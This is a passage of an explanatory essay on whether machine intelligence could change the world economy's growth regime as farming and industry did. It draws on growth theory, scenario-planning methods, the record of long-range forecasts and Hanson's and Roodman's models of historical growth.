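# What could make the future unlike the present, and whether machine intelligence is such a cause

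## The question and the ideas it rests on

At least twice, after people took up farming and again after they took up industry, economies went on to grow faster than ever before. Forecasts of the next hundred years usually assume no such break. They expect those years to be much like the last hundred, with new products, new governments, some wars and an economy that grows by a few per cent a year. That assumption holds up well for most changes, but it failed in those two cases. Research on such breaks draws on economic history, growth theory and forecasting, and much of it now concerns whether machines able to do most mental work would cause another.

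Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued in a 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, that most innovations happen within an era of growth and don't change its growth rate. His examples were fire, writing, computers and plastics. A very few innovations do change the rate, and he thought one of these led to farming and another to industry. He estimated that world output doubled about every 900 years in the farming era and now doubles about every 15 years. In his account, ordinary inventions have little effect on growth because an economy has so many parts that even a very large gain in one does little for the whole. For example, the computing power available at a given price doubled every couple of years, yet people typing the same documents noticed only a small improvement.

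Hanson thought machine intelligence was the most likely cause of another such break. The printed article opens by predicting, without qualification, a change "more dramatic" than farming or industry. Hanson pointed out on his blog that in his last draft he had written only that such a change "may" come and might be "just as dramatic", so it is fairer to hold him to the draft.

### What counts as a driver

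A driver is a cause that could make the future differ from the present. Nearly everything fits that definition, so we assess a driver by how much the world with it would differ from the world without it, in how many parts of life, and for how long.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, sort technologies by much the same tests: how extreme a change is, how broad it is, and whether it is practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group has the knowledge and resources to undo it. Nuclear weapons permanently changed war and diplomacy but left most of daily life alone, while electricity affected almost everything. On their reading, though, electricity did not by itself shift long-run measures of human well-being as the industrial revolution did, and they reserve their top level for changes on the scale of farming and industry.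 The levels may differ greatly in importance. Muehlhauser, in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, guesses that a universal cure for cancer would matter vastly less than AI systems able to automate most human labour.

The comparison has a catch, which is that somebody must decide what the world "without" the driver contains. Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876 as Alexander Graham Bell. Take away Bell and telephones probably arrive a little later; take away the telephone and a century of business and family life looks different. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, give a formula that keeps such cases apart. Let $V$ be the total value that some feature of the world contributes and $T$ the time it lasts, and let $\Delta V$ and $\Delta T$ be the differences that an event makes to them. Then

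$$\Delta V = \frac{\Delta V}{\Delta T} \times T \times \frac{\Delta T}{T}$$

The factors on the right are the feature's significance (value per unit of added time), its persistence, and its contingency (the share of its duration that depends on the event). Suppose telephones last 200 years and Bell brought them forward by two. Then the contingency on Bell is 2/200, or 1%, while the contingency on anyone inventing a telephone at all is 100%. The algebra is trivial, since the terms cancel, but it is useful because it makes people specify which comparison they mean. For a driver, the relevant comparison is with a world that has no telephone, because the question is what the technology does, not who deserves credit for inventing it.

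A driver can also be a cluster of technologies rather than a single device. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no consensus that any one technology produced a change as large as the industrial revolution. Clusters of technologies, perhaps together with social conditions, seem to have produced it. This is in tension with Hanson's description of one innovation behind each break, though his argument still holds if "innovation" can mean a cluster. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that AI may be a cluster too, in the sense of an underlying method that yields language processing, vision and robotics.

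### A one-time gain, a spurt and a regime change

A growth regime is a long period in which output grows at roughly one rate or by one rule. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) calls it a growth mode. The definition includes "or by one rule" because the pattern of past growth is disputed. As Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* explains, the past may divide into distinct phases, each with its own growth rate, or it may be one long acceleration in which a growing population found more ideas and those ideas supported further population growth. A regime change is a lasting move from one growth regime to another.

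Two lesser outcomes can be mistaken for a regime change. One is a one-time gain in output. Lucas, in *On the mechanics of economic development* (1988), separates "level effects", which raise the path of output without making it steeper, from "growth effects", which change the slope. Suppose a country removes an inefficiency that had been reducing its output by 5%. Lucas calls a gain of that size enormous, but if it arrives over ten years, it adds about half a percentage point to annual growth in those years and nothing afterwards, although the country stays permanently richer.

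The other is a temporary spurt, which can look far more impressive while it lasts. West Germany grew faster than the United States for decades after 1945 because the war had left its output far below what its economy could sustain. According to the teaching notebook *Using the Solow Growth Model*, the recovery was over by 1980, and German income per person was growing at the American rate.

By comparison, a regime change that permanently lifts growth from 2% to 3% a year makes output about 5% higher after five years than it would otherwise have been, which matches Lucas's enormous gain. After a century, output is 2.65 times what it would have been.

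In the early years, growth figures alone may not show which of these is under way. The mechanism is a better guide. A country can remove its trade barriers or rebuild its bombed factories only once, but a cause that keeps raising productivity has no such natural end. Lucas thought it was very hard to change a whole economy's growth rate. His favourite illustration was the economist Edward Denison's estimate that ending all crime and reforming every criminal would add at most 0.03 of a percentage point to American growth. But his view depends on the theory he was describing, in which technical change arrives from outside at a fixed rate, so almost any policy has only a level effect by construction. Even in that theory, a cause that sped up technical change would have a growth effect.

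### Doubling times

The doubling time of a quantity is the time it takes to double at its current growth rate. Something that grows by a fraction $g$ each year doubles in $\ln 2 / \ln(1+g)$ years. (At low rates, 70 divided by the percentage comes close.)

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after 25 years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | about 900 years | 1.02 |
| 2% | 35 years | 1.6 |
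| 4.7% | 15 years | 3.2 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | about 700 |

The top row is roughly Hanson's farming era, and the 15-year row is his industrial one. American output per person has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, as Jones (2026) notes in *AI and Our Economic Future*. That is lower than Hanson's industrial figure partly because he measures total output, which also rises with population. The 30% row marks the usual threshold for "explosive growth", which Tom Davidson defined in a 2021 report as growth in world product of more than 30% a year. Such growth could hardly last a century, since it would multiply output about 250 billion times, so it would be a short regime or a spurt.

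### A restaurant with a faster oven

A kitchen can illustrate the terms growth theory uses for production. Three cooks and one oven produce 100 meals a night. The cooks are labour, the oven is capital, and both are inputs. If the owner rearranges the work stations and the same cooks and oven then produce 110 meals, output has risen without any increase in inputs. Economists call the growth that labour and capital don't account for growth in total factor productivity, and they often treat it as a rough measure of improvements in technology and organisation.

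In the theory that Lucas reviews, this leftover is the source of all long-run growth in output per person. The long-run growth rate is $\mu/(1-\beta)$, where $\mu$ is the rate of technical change and $1-\beta$ is labour's share of national income. His American figures for 1909 to 1957 are 1.05% a year for $\mu$ and 0.75 for $1-\beta$, which give growth of 1.4% a year. Growth exceeds $\mu$ because an economy with better technology also builds more capital. The saving rate does not appear in the formula, so a country that saves more becomes richer but does not grow faster in the long run.

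Now the owner buys an oven that bakes twice as fast and hires no more cooks. The number of extra meals depends on how well ovens can stand in for cooks. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures this: it is the percentage by which a business shifts its mix of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Below 1, each input is essential. Suppose that oven and cooks count equally at the start and that $\sigma$ is 0.5. The number of meals is then

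$$\frac{100}{0.5/K + 0.5/L}$$

where $K$ is oven capacity and $L$ the cooks' labour, each measured against its starting level. Doubling the oven gives 133 meals. An oven ten times as fast gives 182, and no oven, however fast, gets the kitchen past 200, because the cooks still chop and plate by hand. That handwork is a weak link: an essential task that improves slowly and so limits total output. If $\sigma$ were 1, the tenfold oven would give 316 meals and there would be no ceiling.

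Lucas inferred that $\sigma$ is below 1 in real economies because labour takes a larger share of income in rich countries than in poor ones. Rich countries have much more capital per worker, so we would expect labour's share to be smaller there if capital had replaced workers easily. But this evidence concerns past machines, which mostly made workers such as cooks and clerks more productive. A machine able to do a clerk's whole job would change how easily capital can replace labour, so we cannot determine its effects from the old estimate.

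### Machine intelligence

Machine intelligence means machines that can do most of the mental tasks people are paid for. The machines need not be conscious, resemble people, or surpass them. Hanson argued in IEEE Spectrum that machines able to do most important mental tasks as well as humans would be enough for very fast growth.

Others set a higher threshold. Davidson's later report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks. Jones asks what would follow if machines, with robots for the physical work, could do every task a human can. As in the kitchen example, the difference between "most" and "all" could matter a great deal, because automating most tasks brings a limited gain if the remaining ones are essential and hard to speed up.

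The AI systems of late 2026 fall short of all these definitions, although they do better than people on some tests. In slides for a talk in May 2026, Jones cited Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which outperforms every human on the company's two-hour coding exam. Newer systems have since surpassed it. But exam problems are set in advance, along with the criteria for an answer, while a large part of paid mental work consists of finding out what the problem is. In the working-paper version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Machine intelligence would also have to make most of those decisions, across most occupations.

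The definition leaves open how machine intelligence is built and when it is put to use. Hanson guessed in 2008 that copying human brains in software offered the best chance of machine intelligence within a century. Today's AI systems were built differently, but either method would count. The definition also requires only that machines be able to do the work, not that they be employed to do it. Machine intelligence could therefore exist for some years before firms reorganised around it, and it would have little effect on world product in the meantime.

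### What output leaves out

World product is the value of everything produced in the world in a year. The national version is gross domestic product (GDP), which the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, defines as the market value of final goods and services produced inside a country's borders in a year. "Real" growth is growth adjusted for changing prices.

The economist Anton Korinek conceded on the podcast Clearer Thinking that GDP leaves out love and unspoiled nature, and that it counts hiring extra security guards during a crime wave as a gain. But he defended it as a year-to-year guide because the other things people care about do not change that quickly. This defence is sensible in ordinary times and weakest during a regime change, when those other things might well change quickly.

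For the industrial revolution the yardstick does well. Muehlhauser collected six long-run measures: life expectancy, output per person, extreme poverty, energy use, war-making capacity and the share of people living in democracies. He judges the gains since industrialisation to be vastly larger than any earlier fluctuation. Average life expectancy may have shifted by about five years over the whole pre-industrial period; by 2000 it stood some 36 years above its pre-industrial peak. (He found no usable long-run data on happiness or on social ties.)

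Farming is a harder case. In the estimates Muehlhauser uses, output per person stayed between roughly 90 and 200 dollars, in 1990 prices, from ancient times until 1800. World product grew over those millennia mainly because the population did, and we can't tell from the total how many people shared it or how they lived. Holden Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, guesses that quality of life fell noticeably with the rise of farming, which probably put more people under strict hierarchy and even slavery, though he says he could easily change his mind.

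Power can also shift without fast growth. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo notes that by 1700 European states ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, while world output still seemed to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity. Growth did not pick up markedly until around 1850. He infers that AI could likewise decide who controls the future before it noticeably affects output. His evidence is strongest for the Americas, since European states took most of the African interior after 1880, with industrial weapons. He also warns against relying heavily on the analogy. But a few clear cases are enough to make slow growth weak evidence that nothing important is happening.

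Population and values can change just as quietly. Hanson, who once used growth rates to tell eras apart, has more recently worked on the worldwide fall in fertility and on cultural drift, which he regards as its underlying cause, according to his home page, *Robin D. Hanson*. If he is right, the number of people alive and what they care about could both be very different after a century of ordinary economic growth.

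## How forecasters list and rank drivers, and how well they have chosen

Population, energy, war, culture and machine intelligence could all make the future differ from the present, and no forecaster has time to study every possible cause closely. Since the 1960s, planners in companies and governments have used a few standard procedures to list drivers and pick out the important ones. Planners now use many of these procedures in scenario planning, where they write several different stories about the future and test a plan against each. According to the Asian Productivity Organization's *Strategic Foresight* (2019), a training manual for government planners, military staff first used formal scenarios in the late 1960s to assess the risks of nuclear war. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell then brought them into business.

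### Making the list

Planners usually begin by scanning social, technological, economic, environmental and political developments one category at a time, so that a team of engineers, for example, does not list only machines. Duperrin and Godet (1973) used this approach in *Méthode de hiérarchisation des éléments d’un système*, when they studied the future of nuclear power for France's atomic energy commission. Their team examined each part of the energy system from six angles (the usual five plus psychology) and agreed on 51 drivers. These included a national aim of energy independence, slower economic growth, industrial farming and a revolutionary invention, such as nuclear fusion or solar energy.

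An entry like number 19 covers a possibility but gives almost no information about it. The same heading would have covered both an invention that cut French electricity bills by a tenth and one that changed the pace of economic growth. Later guidance is more demanding. In *Structural Analysis with the MICMAC Method & Actors' Strategy with MACTOR Method*, Arcade, Godet and colleagues advise teams to interview outside experts, keep the list to about 80 entries at most, and write a note on each one covering the past trend and any break in it that people expect, hope for or fear.

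### Trends and critical uncertainties

Planners often sort their list of drivers on a grid of impact against uncertainty. In the version described in *A scenario-based approach to strategic planning* (Wulf, Brands and Meissner, 2011), participants rate each driver from 1 to 10 on both scales. The team then largely ignores drivers with low impact. A driver with high impact and low or medium uncertainty, such as the ageing of Germany's population, counts as a trend and can go into every scenario. A driver that scores high on both is a critical uncertainty. The team groups the critical uncertainties under two headings and combines two possible outcomes for each heading to produce four scenarios.

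Wulf and colleagues applied this to European airlines and identified six critical uncertainties, including economic growth, the spread of low-cost carriers and geopolitical stability. They grouped the six under customers' price sensitivity and industry regulation. Better video conferencing was on the grid but not among the six, and they did not name a pandemic as a driver. Nine years later a pandemic grounded most of Europe's airliners and moved business meetings to video. There was a precedent in the SARS outbreak of 2003, which had emptied planes in Asia, though nobody in 2011 could have predicted when the later pandemic would come.

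The grid also works badly for unlikely events. A panel that feels sure machines will not do most mental work within its horizon would give machine intelligence a low uncertainty score, the same score it would give Germany's ageing, which it feels sure will happen. In practice the panel would probably lower the impact score or leave machine intelligence off the list. Either way, the scenarios would leave out a very large change that has a small probability.

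### Cross-impact analysis

Sorting drivers one at a time leaves out how they affect one another, so cross-impact analysis adjusts each event's probability to account for the others. Gordon (1994), in *Cross-Impact Method*, recalls that he and Olaf Helmer devised the method in 1966 and first used it in a promotional card game for an aluminium company. Players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether the event on each card happened, and the back of the card showed how that event changed the chances of the others. In 1968 Gordon and Hayward turned the game into a computer program.

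Users of the method first choose the events, usually between 10 and 40, and experts estimate the probability of each by some future year. The experts then consider the events in pairs: if event $m$ happens, what is the new probability of event $n$? Their answers have to be consistent with the first set of estimates. Suppose they gave $n$ a 50% chance and $m$ a 60% chance. Out of 100 imagined futures, $n$ happens in 50 and $m$ in 60, so at least 10 must contain both, and the experts can't then claim that $m$ rules out $n$. In general,

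$$\frac{P(n)+P(m)-1}{P(m)} \;\le\; P(n\mid m) \;\le\; \frac{P(n)}{P(m)}$$

In this case, the allowed range is 17% to 83%. An expert who answers 90% has to revise one of the estimates, and Gordon thinks learning from such corrections is a major benefit of the exercise.

The program works with odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. In one of Gordon's examples, an event has a 25% chance, or odds of 0.33. If a second event happened, it would raise that chance to 60%, or odds of 1.5, so the second event multiplies the odds by 4.5. The program picks an event at random, draws a random number to decide whether it happens, adjusts the odds of the remaining events, and repeats these steps until it has decided every event. After many runs, the share of runs in which an event happened becomes that event's new probability.

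Gordon's fullest example concerns the chemical industry. The experts gave a 25% chance that computers would take over much of chemical research and a 20% chance that conventional research would yield declining returns. They judged that the first event would cut the chance of the second to 5%. Yet when Gordon made the first event certain and reran the program, the chance of the second fell only to 13%. This is probably because the program settles events in random order. In about half the runs it settles the second event before the first, too early for computer chemistry to affect it, and the midpoint between 20% and 5% is about 13%. The other results he prints also fit this explanation. This version of the method therefore does not represent which event would come first in the real world, and that limits its use for studying a driver that might change everything after it.

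Gordon acknowledges other drawbacks. The method omits any influence that users don't list. Ten events require 90 judgments of conditional probability and forty require 1,560, and he warns that the "chances for falling asleep before completion are high." Nobody has shown that experts judge conditional probabilities better than unconditional ones. The method also considers events only in pairs, although three or more may have a combined effect. If a cluster of technologies and social conditions produced the industrial revolution, as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest, a method limited to pairs could easily miss the next such change.

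### Structural analysis

In structural analysis, which Godet developed with Duperrin for the nuclear study, a team grades how strongly each driver influences each of the others, without assigning probabilities. The drivers form both the rows and the columns of a table. Arcade and colleagues use 3 for a strong direct influence, 2 for an average one, 1 for a weak one and a blank for none. The sum of a row gives a driver's direct influence, and the sum of a column gives its direct dependence. With 70 drivers, a team must answer almost 5,000 questions, and in their experience about 20% of the cells in a good table are filled. They warn teams not to record a direct link when the influence runs through another driver on the list, or when two drivers move together only because a third moves both.

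Here is an invented example with four drivers. Each row shows how strongly one driver affects the others.

| | Population | Energy cost | Trade rules | Machine intelligence | Direct influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Energy cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Trade rules | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Machine intelligence | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

By direct influence, trade rules come second and energy cost third. But energy cost strongly affects machine intelligence, since computers need electricity, and machine intelligence affects everything else. A forecaster can count such two-step chains by multiplying the grades along each chain and adding the results. Energy cost has a grade of 3 on machine intelligence, whose own influence totals 5, so energy cost's two-step score is 3 × 5 = 15. Trade rules have a grade of 2 on both population and energy cost, whose own influences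 total 2 and 3 respectively, so their two-step score is 2 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 10.

Squaring the matrix does the same sum for every row at once and gives 7, 15, 10 and 16, so energy cost now ranks above trade rules. Duperrin and Godet wrote a computer program, MICMAC, to rank drivers by the loops of influence they take part in. When they counted all the chains, they found the same kind of reversal, and some drivers that had looked minor turned out to be very important.

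Analysts normally lengthen the chains until the ranking settles. Three-step chains give scores of 25, 48, 44 and 57, which leaves the order unchanged. But which driver comes second depends on a single grade. If the team grades energy's effect on machine intelligence as average (2) instead of strong (3), energy cost still leads trade rules by 10 to 8 over two steps, but it trails by 28 to 32 over three steps and stays behind over longer chains.

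Machine intelligence ranks first here only because of the invented grades. The scale is also too short to distinguish very large drivers from large ones. A driver that doubled the growth rate of every industry and one that raised each industry's costs by a fifth might both get a 3 everywhere. Structural analysis helps to find drivers that act through other drivers, but someone still has to estimate how much output, or anything else, would change.

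### AI in official lists

Official trend reports mostly list AI under technology. The US National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040* (2021) starts from four structural forces: demographics and human development, the environment, economics, and technology. It places AI under technology, with biotechnology, new materials and space. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends: Out to 2055* (2024) has six drivers: competition between powers, demographic pressure, climate and the environment, technology and connectivity, the economy and energy, and inequality and governance. It also places AI mainly under technology.

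Both reports recognise that AI affects other drivers and discuss what it could do to jobs and military power, but neither ranks it beside population or climate as a separate driver. *Global Trends 2040* ends with five scenarios, which include a revival of democracy, a world split into separate economic blocs and a global food crisis. Machine intelligence is not the main driver in any of them. The report came out 20 months before ChatGPT and had to cover the concerns of every region and ministry, so a broad heading was a natural choice.

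The choice of heading still affects the ranking. Suppose a team replaced machine intelligence in the invented table with "technology". Most technologies depend less on cheap electricity than large AI systems do, so the team might well lower the grade for that dependence from 3 to 2, and energy cost would again rank below trade rules. To find out whether machine intelligence could drive the other changes in the table, a reader first has to separate it from the rest of technology.

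### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright asked eight experts from industry and universities to grade each item on a five-point scale. The top two grades were for forecasts that had come true, and an item counted as correct if its average grade was the second-highest or better.

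The judges passed about 45% of the items. They gave the highest ratings to cheap worldwide communication, the pervasive use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts direct to homes and the many uses of lasers. They rated human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining and an inexpensive defence against ballistic missiles near the bottom.

Getting 45 out of 100 right could be a good result for bold forecasts, and nobody polled other experts in 1967 for comparison. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) mainly criticizes Kahn and Wiener's confidence. They wrote that responsible people could argue for a "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90 to 95% of cases. Muehlhauser considers a milder reading, in which "great likelihood" might mean a probability of only 65 to 90%.

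He rejects it because the book has a second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which the authors put at even odds, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range is 5 to 1, or 83%, so they must have thought each of the hundred innovations on the first list was more likely than that. On this reading, they expected well over 80 successes and got about 45. The inference seems reasonable, although the authors also wrote that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

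Albright reports that about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, while no other field did better than 50%. He recommends looking for technologies whose capabilities keep rising while their costs keep falling, because cheaper technology brings in more people who improve it. AI systems come from the field with the best record and their abilities have grown along such a trend, which is a reason to take forecasts of continued improvement seriously.

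But the judges scored only whether an innovation arrived. Business computers and satellite television each counted as one success, and nobody checked whether Kahn and Wiener had known which would matter more. We can learn little about growth even from their computer forecast, which was one of their best. In 2008 Hanson listed computers among the important innovations that had left the growth rate unchanged. A forecaster can therefore be right that a driver is coming and still misjudge how large its effect will be.

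### The Limits to Growth

Most long-range forecasts assume that growth will continue. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues wrote for the Club of Rome, is an exception. They built a computer model of population, food, industrial output, pollution and non-renewable resources. They followed the approach of the engineer Jay Forrester, whose earlier models Arcade and colleagues credit with providing the first justifications for structural analysis. In the model's standard run, industry uses up the resources that are easiest to reach, and extraction then takes more and more capital. Too little remains to replace worn-out machinery, so industrial output falls during the twenty-first century, followed by food and population.

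In 2008 Graham Turner compared the model with thirty years of data and found that the standard run fitted well. Gaya Herrington repeated the comparison with newer data in 2021 and found that two other runs fitted best, one that assumed larger resources and one that assumed rapid technical progress. In both, industrial growth stops within a decade or two of her study, but only the run with larger resources ends in collapse.

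These checks provide weaker support than they seem to, because the runs stay close together until about 2020. A good fit up to then mostly confirms that population and industry kept growing, which extending the 1972 trend in a straight line would also have predicted. Any decline would come in years that nobody has yet been able to check.

In 1973, the economist William Nordhaus objected to the structure of such models, arguing that Forrester's version left out the effect of prices. When a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it or find substitutes. Choosing the right drivers would not have been enough if the links between them were wrong.

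### What the wider record can tell us

Two famous books are a small sample, and people on both sides tend to pick the examples that suit them. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for more systematic evidence on forecasts of ten years or more and concluded that the past exercises he found teach very little. Many forecasts are too vague to score. One, from 1964, was that automation would advance by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear whether a machine that can only pass IQ tests would count, or one that beats people at chess.

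Two other forecasts were clear enough to check, and both were close. A 1980 forecast put world population at 6.35 billion in 2000, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million in 2000, and it was about 370. Forecasters would expect to do well on both quantities because they change slowly, but two cases are too few to show that such forecasts are generally accurate.

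Muehlhauser also commissioned a larger study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), which aimed to check at least 400 forecasts. He found its results hard to learn from too. Forecasters had rarely stated how confident they were, so someone who was right half the time might have been well calibrated or very overconfident. The forecasts usually couldn't be compared with those of a simple method, such as continuing the existing trend. And since few sponsors had planned to check the answers, the forecasters had little reason to work hard at being accurate.

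The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems. He asked experts questions with a fixed set of answers, so that he could compare their accuracy with random guessing. Some questions looked 25 years ahead, but when he published in 2005, he had few results for forecasts beyond five years. People sometimes cite his results to show that expert accuracy declines toward chance by five years out. Muehlhauser agrees that it declined, but found the drop smaller than the claim had led him to expect.

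Tetlock and colleagues reported in 2023 that, over longer periods, specialists were better than non-specialists at forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at forecasting changes to national borders. Neither kind of event resembles a regime change, so the best long-range data available don't show whether anyone can forecast one.

### Why panels tend to miss breaks

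A panel has a good statistical reason to predict that no break will come. The last 10,000 years contain 400 periods of 25 years. If breaks began in two of them, one with farming and one with industry, a panel that always predicted "no break" would have been right 398 times, or 99.5% of the time. This count is rough, since both changes took far longer than 25 years. Any scoring rule that counts every period equally will rank such a panel above one that occasionally raises a false alarm.

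Averaging has a similar effect. Suppose that one member of a ten-person panel gives machine intelligence an impact of 10 and the other nine give it 2. The average is 2.8, so the team ignores the driver. The lone member may well be mistaken, but the average would be the same if she were right. A team that also looked at the spread of scores would see the disagreement and could discuss it.

Forecasters also tend to assume that today's arrangements will continue. In a foreword to Duperrin and Godet's study, L. Thiriet objected that extrapolation assumes present structures will persist, and so works only over fairly short periods. The Asian Productivity Organization adds that people give extra weight to recent information and to information that confirms their beliefs.

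*Lack of imagination can stifle progress* reports the economist Nathan Rosenberg's argument that people who saw major inventions arrive often misjudged their effects. It gives the example of Western Union, which turned down the chance to buy Bell's telephone patent for $100,000. In the late 1970s, IBM estimated the size of the personal computer market over the next decade. The actual figure was 25 million machines, about 100 times IBM's estimate according to the Asian Productivity Organization. IBM had identified the product but misjudged its importance, and judging importance is what matters most for ranking drivers.

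### Preparing instead of predicting

Defenders of scenarios reply that this record is irrelevant, because scenarios are meant to prepare people for several conflicting futures, not to predict one. According to the Asian Productivity Organization's manual, Shell's planners were readier than competitors for the oil crises of the 1970s because they had imagined surprising futures. In South Africa in the early 1990s, people from across society spent a year writing four stories about life after apartheid, three of them warnings and one a shared recovery. The manual presents this as a way of bringing divided groups together. The French school makes a related claim. The journal article *Prospective. A Brief Methodological Guide* distinguishes the school's approach from ordinary forecasting because its analysts include discontinuities and ruptures.

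This is a fair answer to anyone who grades scenarios as if they were predictions. A company can learn that its plan would fail if oil prices tripled, even if it doesn't know how likely that is. But the evidence for the benefits is thin. It comes largely from practitioners, and we can't tell from the Shell story how the company would have fared in the 1970s without scenarios.

The reply works less well for choosing between drivers. A team with room for only four scenarios has to judge which drivers are likely and large enough to include, even if nobody writes down a number. The airline scenarios would have helped a carrier prepare for stricter regulation or more price-conscious passengers, but not for empty airports.

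In Godet's full procedure, experts openly estimate the probabilities of different combinations of developments, and the team picks its scenarios from among the most probable. This allows others to check the estimates later. But it tends to exclude the unlikely and very large changes for which preparation would be most useful, so a team that wants to prepare for a regime change would have to reserve a scenario for one.

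## What history shows about changes in the pace of growth

Farming and industry brought the only two clear changes in growth regime on record, and several researchers have used them to judge whether a third is likely. These researchers rely on much the same long-run data on world output. Robin Hanson divides the data into separate growth regimes, while Michael Kremer and David Roodman see one long acceleration, with farming and industry as fluctuations within it. If the pattern holds, both readings imply far faster growth, probably within this century.

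Nobody measured output in 10,000 BCE, so Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, built his output series by multiplying rough estimates of world population and income per person. The series starts with four million people living on $400 a year each (in 1990 dollars), or $1.6 billion in total, and ends with $73.6 trillion in 2019. Before about 1800, any such series mainly tracks population.

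### Hunting, farming and industry as separate regimes

In his simplest estimate for the hunting era, published in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson assumes that the human population grew from about 10,000 two million years ago to about four million when farming began. That is a 400-fold increase, or between eight and nine doublings, so each doubling took roughly a quarter of a million years if growth was steady. Growth in the farming era, with a doubling time of 900 years, was about 250 times as fast. Industrial growth, with a doubling time of 15 years, is 60 times as fast as farming-era growth.

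In his 2000 paper, Hanson fitted the whole series by treating world product as a sum of exponential terms. Each term represents one way of making a living and grows at its own fixed rate from the start. A slow term that starts large dominates for a long time, while a fast term that starts tiny has no visible effect until it overtakes everything else within a few of its own doublings. Roodman points out that, taken literally, this means the beginnings of industry were already growing among our ancestors two million years ago.

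Four terms fitted well, but one of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, corresponds to no known era. It seems to be there only because the industrial revolution was more gradual than a plain sum allows. Hanson therefore tried a second formula, in which an old economy $x$ and a new one $y$ combine as

$$(x^a + y^a)^{1/a}$$

With $a = 1$ this is the plain sum. A larger $a$ makes the switch sharper, and an $a$ close to zero spreads it out. He estimated $a$ at 2.4 for the start of farming and 0.094 for the start of industry. He thinks this difference makes sense because farmers and hunters competed for the same land, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farming.

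| | Sum of four terms | Flexible formula, three terms |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting doubles in | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming doubles in | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed term doubles in | 58 years | none |
| Industry doubles in | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Average error | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Next regime would double in | about 3 weeks to 4 years | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

The bottom row is Hanson's inference. He assumed that the next change would speed up growth by as much as one of the earlier changes did. In the three-term fit, which he preferred, growth sped up by a factor of about 150 to 240 each time, and dividing the doubling time of 6.3 years by those factors gives a new doubling time of one to two weeks. He called this a "remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate", but the precision comes from the choice of formula. The four-term fit describes the past almost as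 well, and with it the same method allows a doubling time as long as four years. Hanson also counted the change from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human populations as an earlier case, although brain size isn't a measure of output. Without it, the three-term fit has only two cases.

Hanson's 2008 article says that if growth sped up by another 60 to 250 times, an economy that doubles in 15 years would double in "a week to a month". This is an arithmetic error, because the correct range is about three weeks to three months. His preferred fit has a doubling time of 6.3 years, which would give about nine days to five and a half weeks, closer to the printed range. He may have carried the range over from that fit, though the article doesn't mention it.

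Hanson's dates for the next change in growth are less reliable than his growth rates. He got the dates by assuming that each regime lasts for a similar number of doublings. By his 2008 count, output had doubled nine times under hunting, seven under farming and ten under industry, which made the next change overdue. If industry lasted for 16 doublings, as brain growth had, the change would come by about 2075. The three-term fit gave dates of 1976 and 1996, both of which had passed when he published it. Cold Takes accepts Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable best guess, but sees no strong reason to expect a series of growth regimes to follow a regular pattern in timing or size.

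In the three-term fit, the industrial economy was still approaching a doubling time of 6.3 years, or growth of nearly 12% a year, so world growth should have kept rising after 2000. But in Roodman's figures, world product took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, longer than the 15-year doubling time Hanson started from.

His theory does suggest where to look for a new regime. If a new way of producing starts small and grows at its own fast rate, a forecaster could find it while it's still too small to affect total output. Hanson's example is science, where the number of journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product still took around a century to double. He is right to offer this only as a weak hint, because he chose it with hindsight from several measures of science that grew at different rates. The number of important discoveries, for instance, doubled every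 20 years, and the number of American engineers every 10.

### More people, more ideas, more people

On the other reading, the same feedback loop has driven growth throughout. More people have more ideas, and ideas that raise food production support more people. The loop can speed up because any number of people can use an idea, unlike other inputs, at the same time. Two farmers can't plough with the same ox at once, but both can use the same way of rotating crops. A discovery therefore does more good in a larger population, which also makes more discoveries.

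Roodman's plainer account, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), gives an example. An economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so each input rises by four units, from 2 to 6, and output rises from 4 to 36. Output grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

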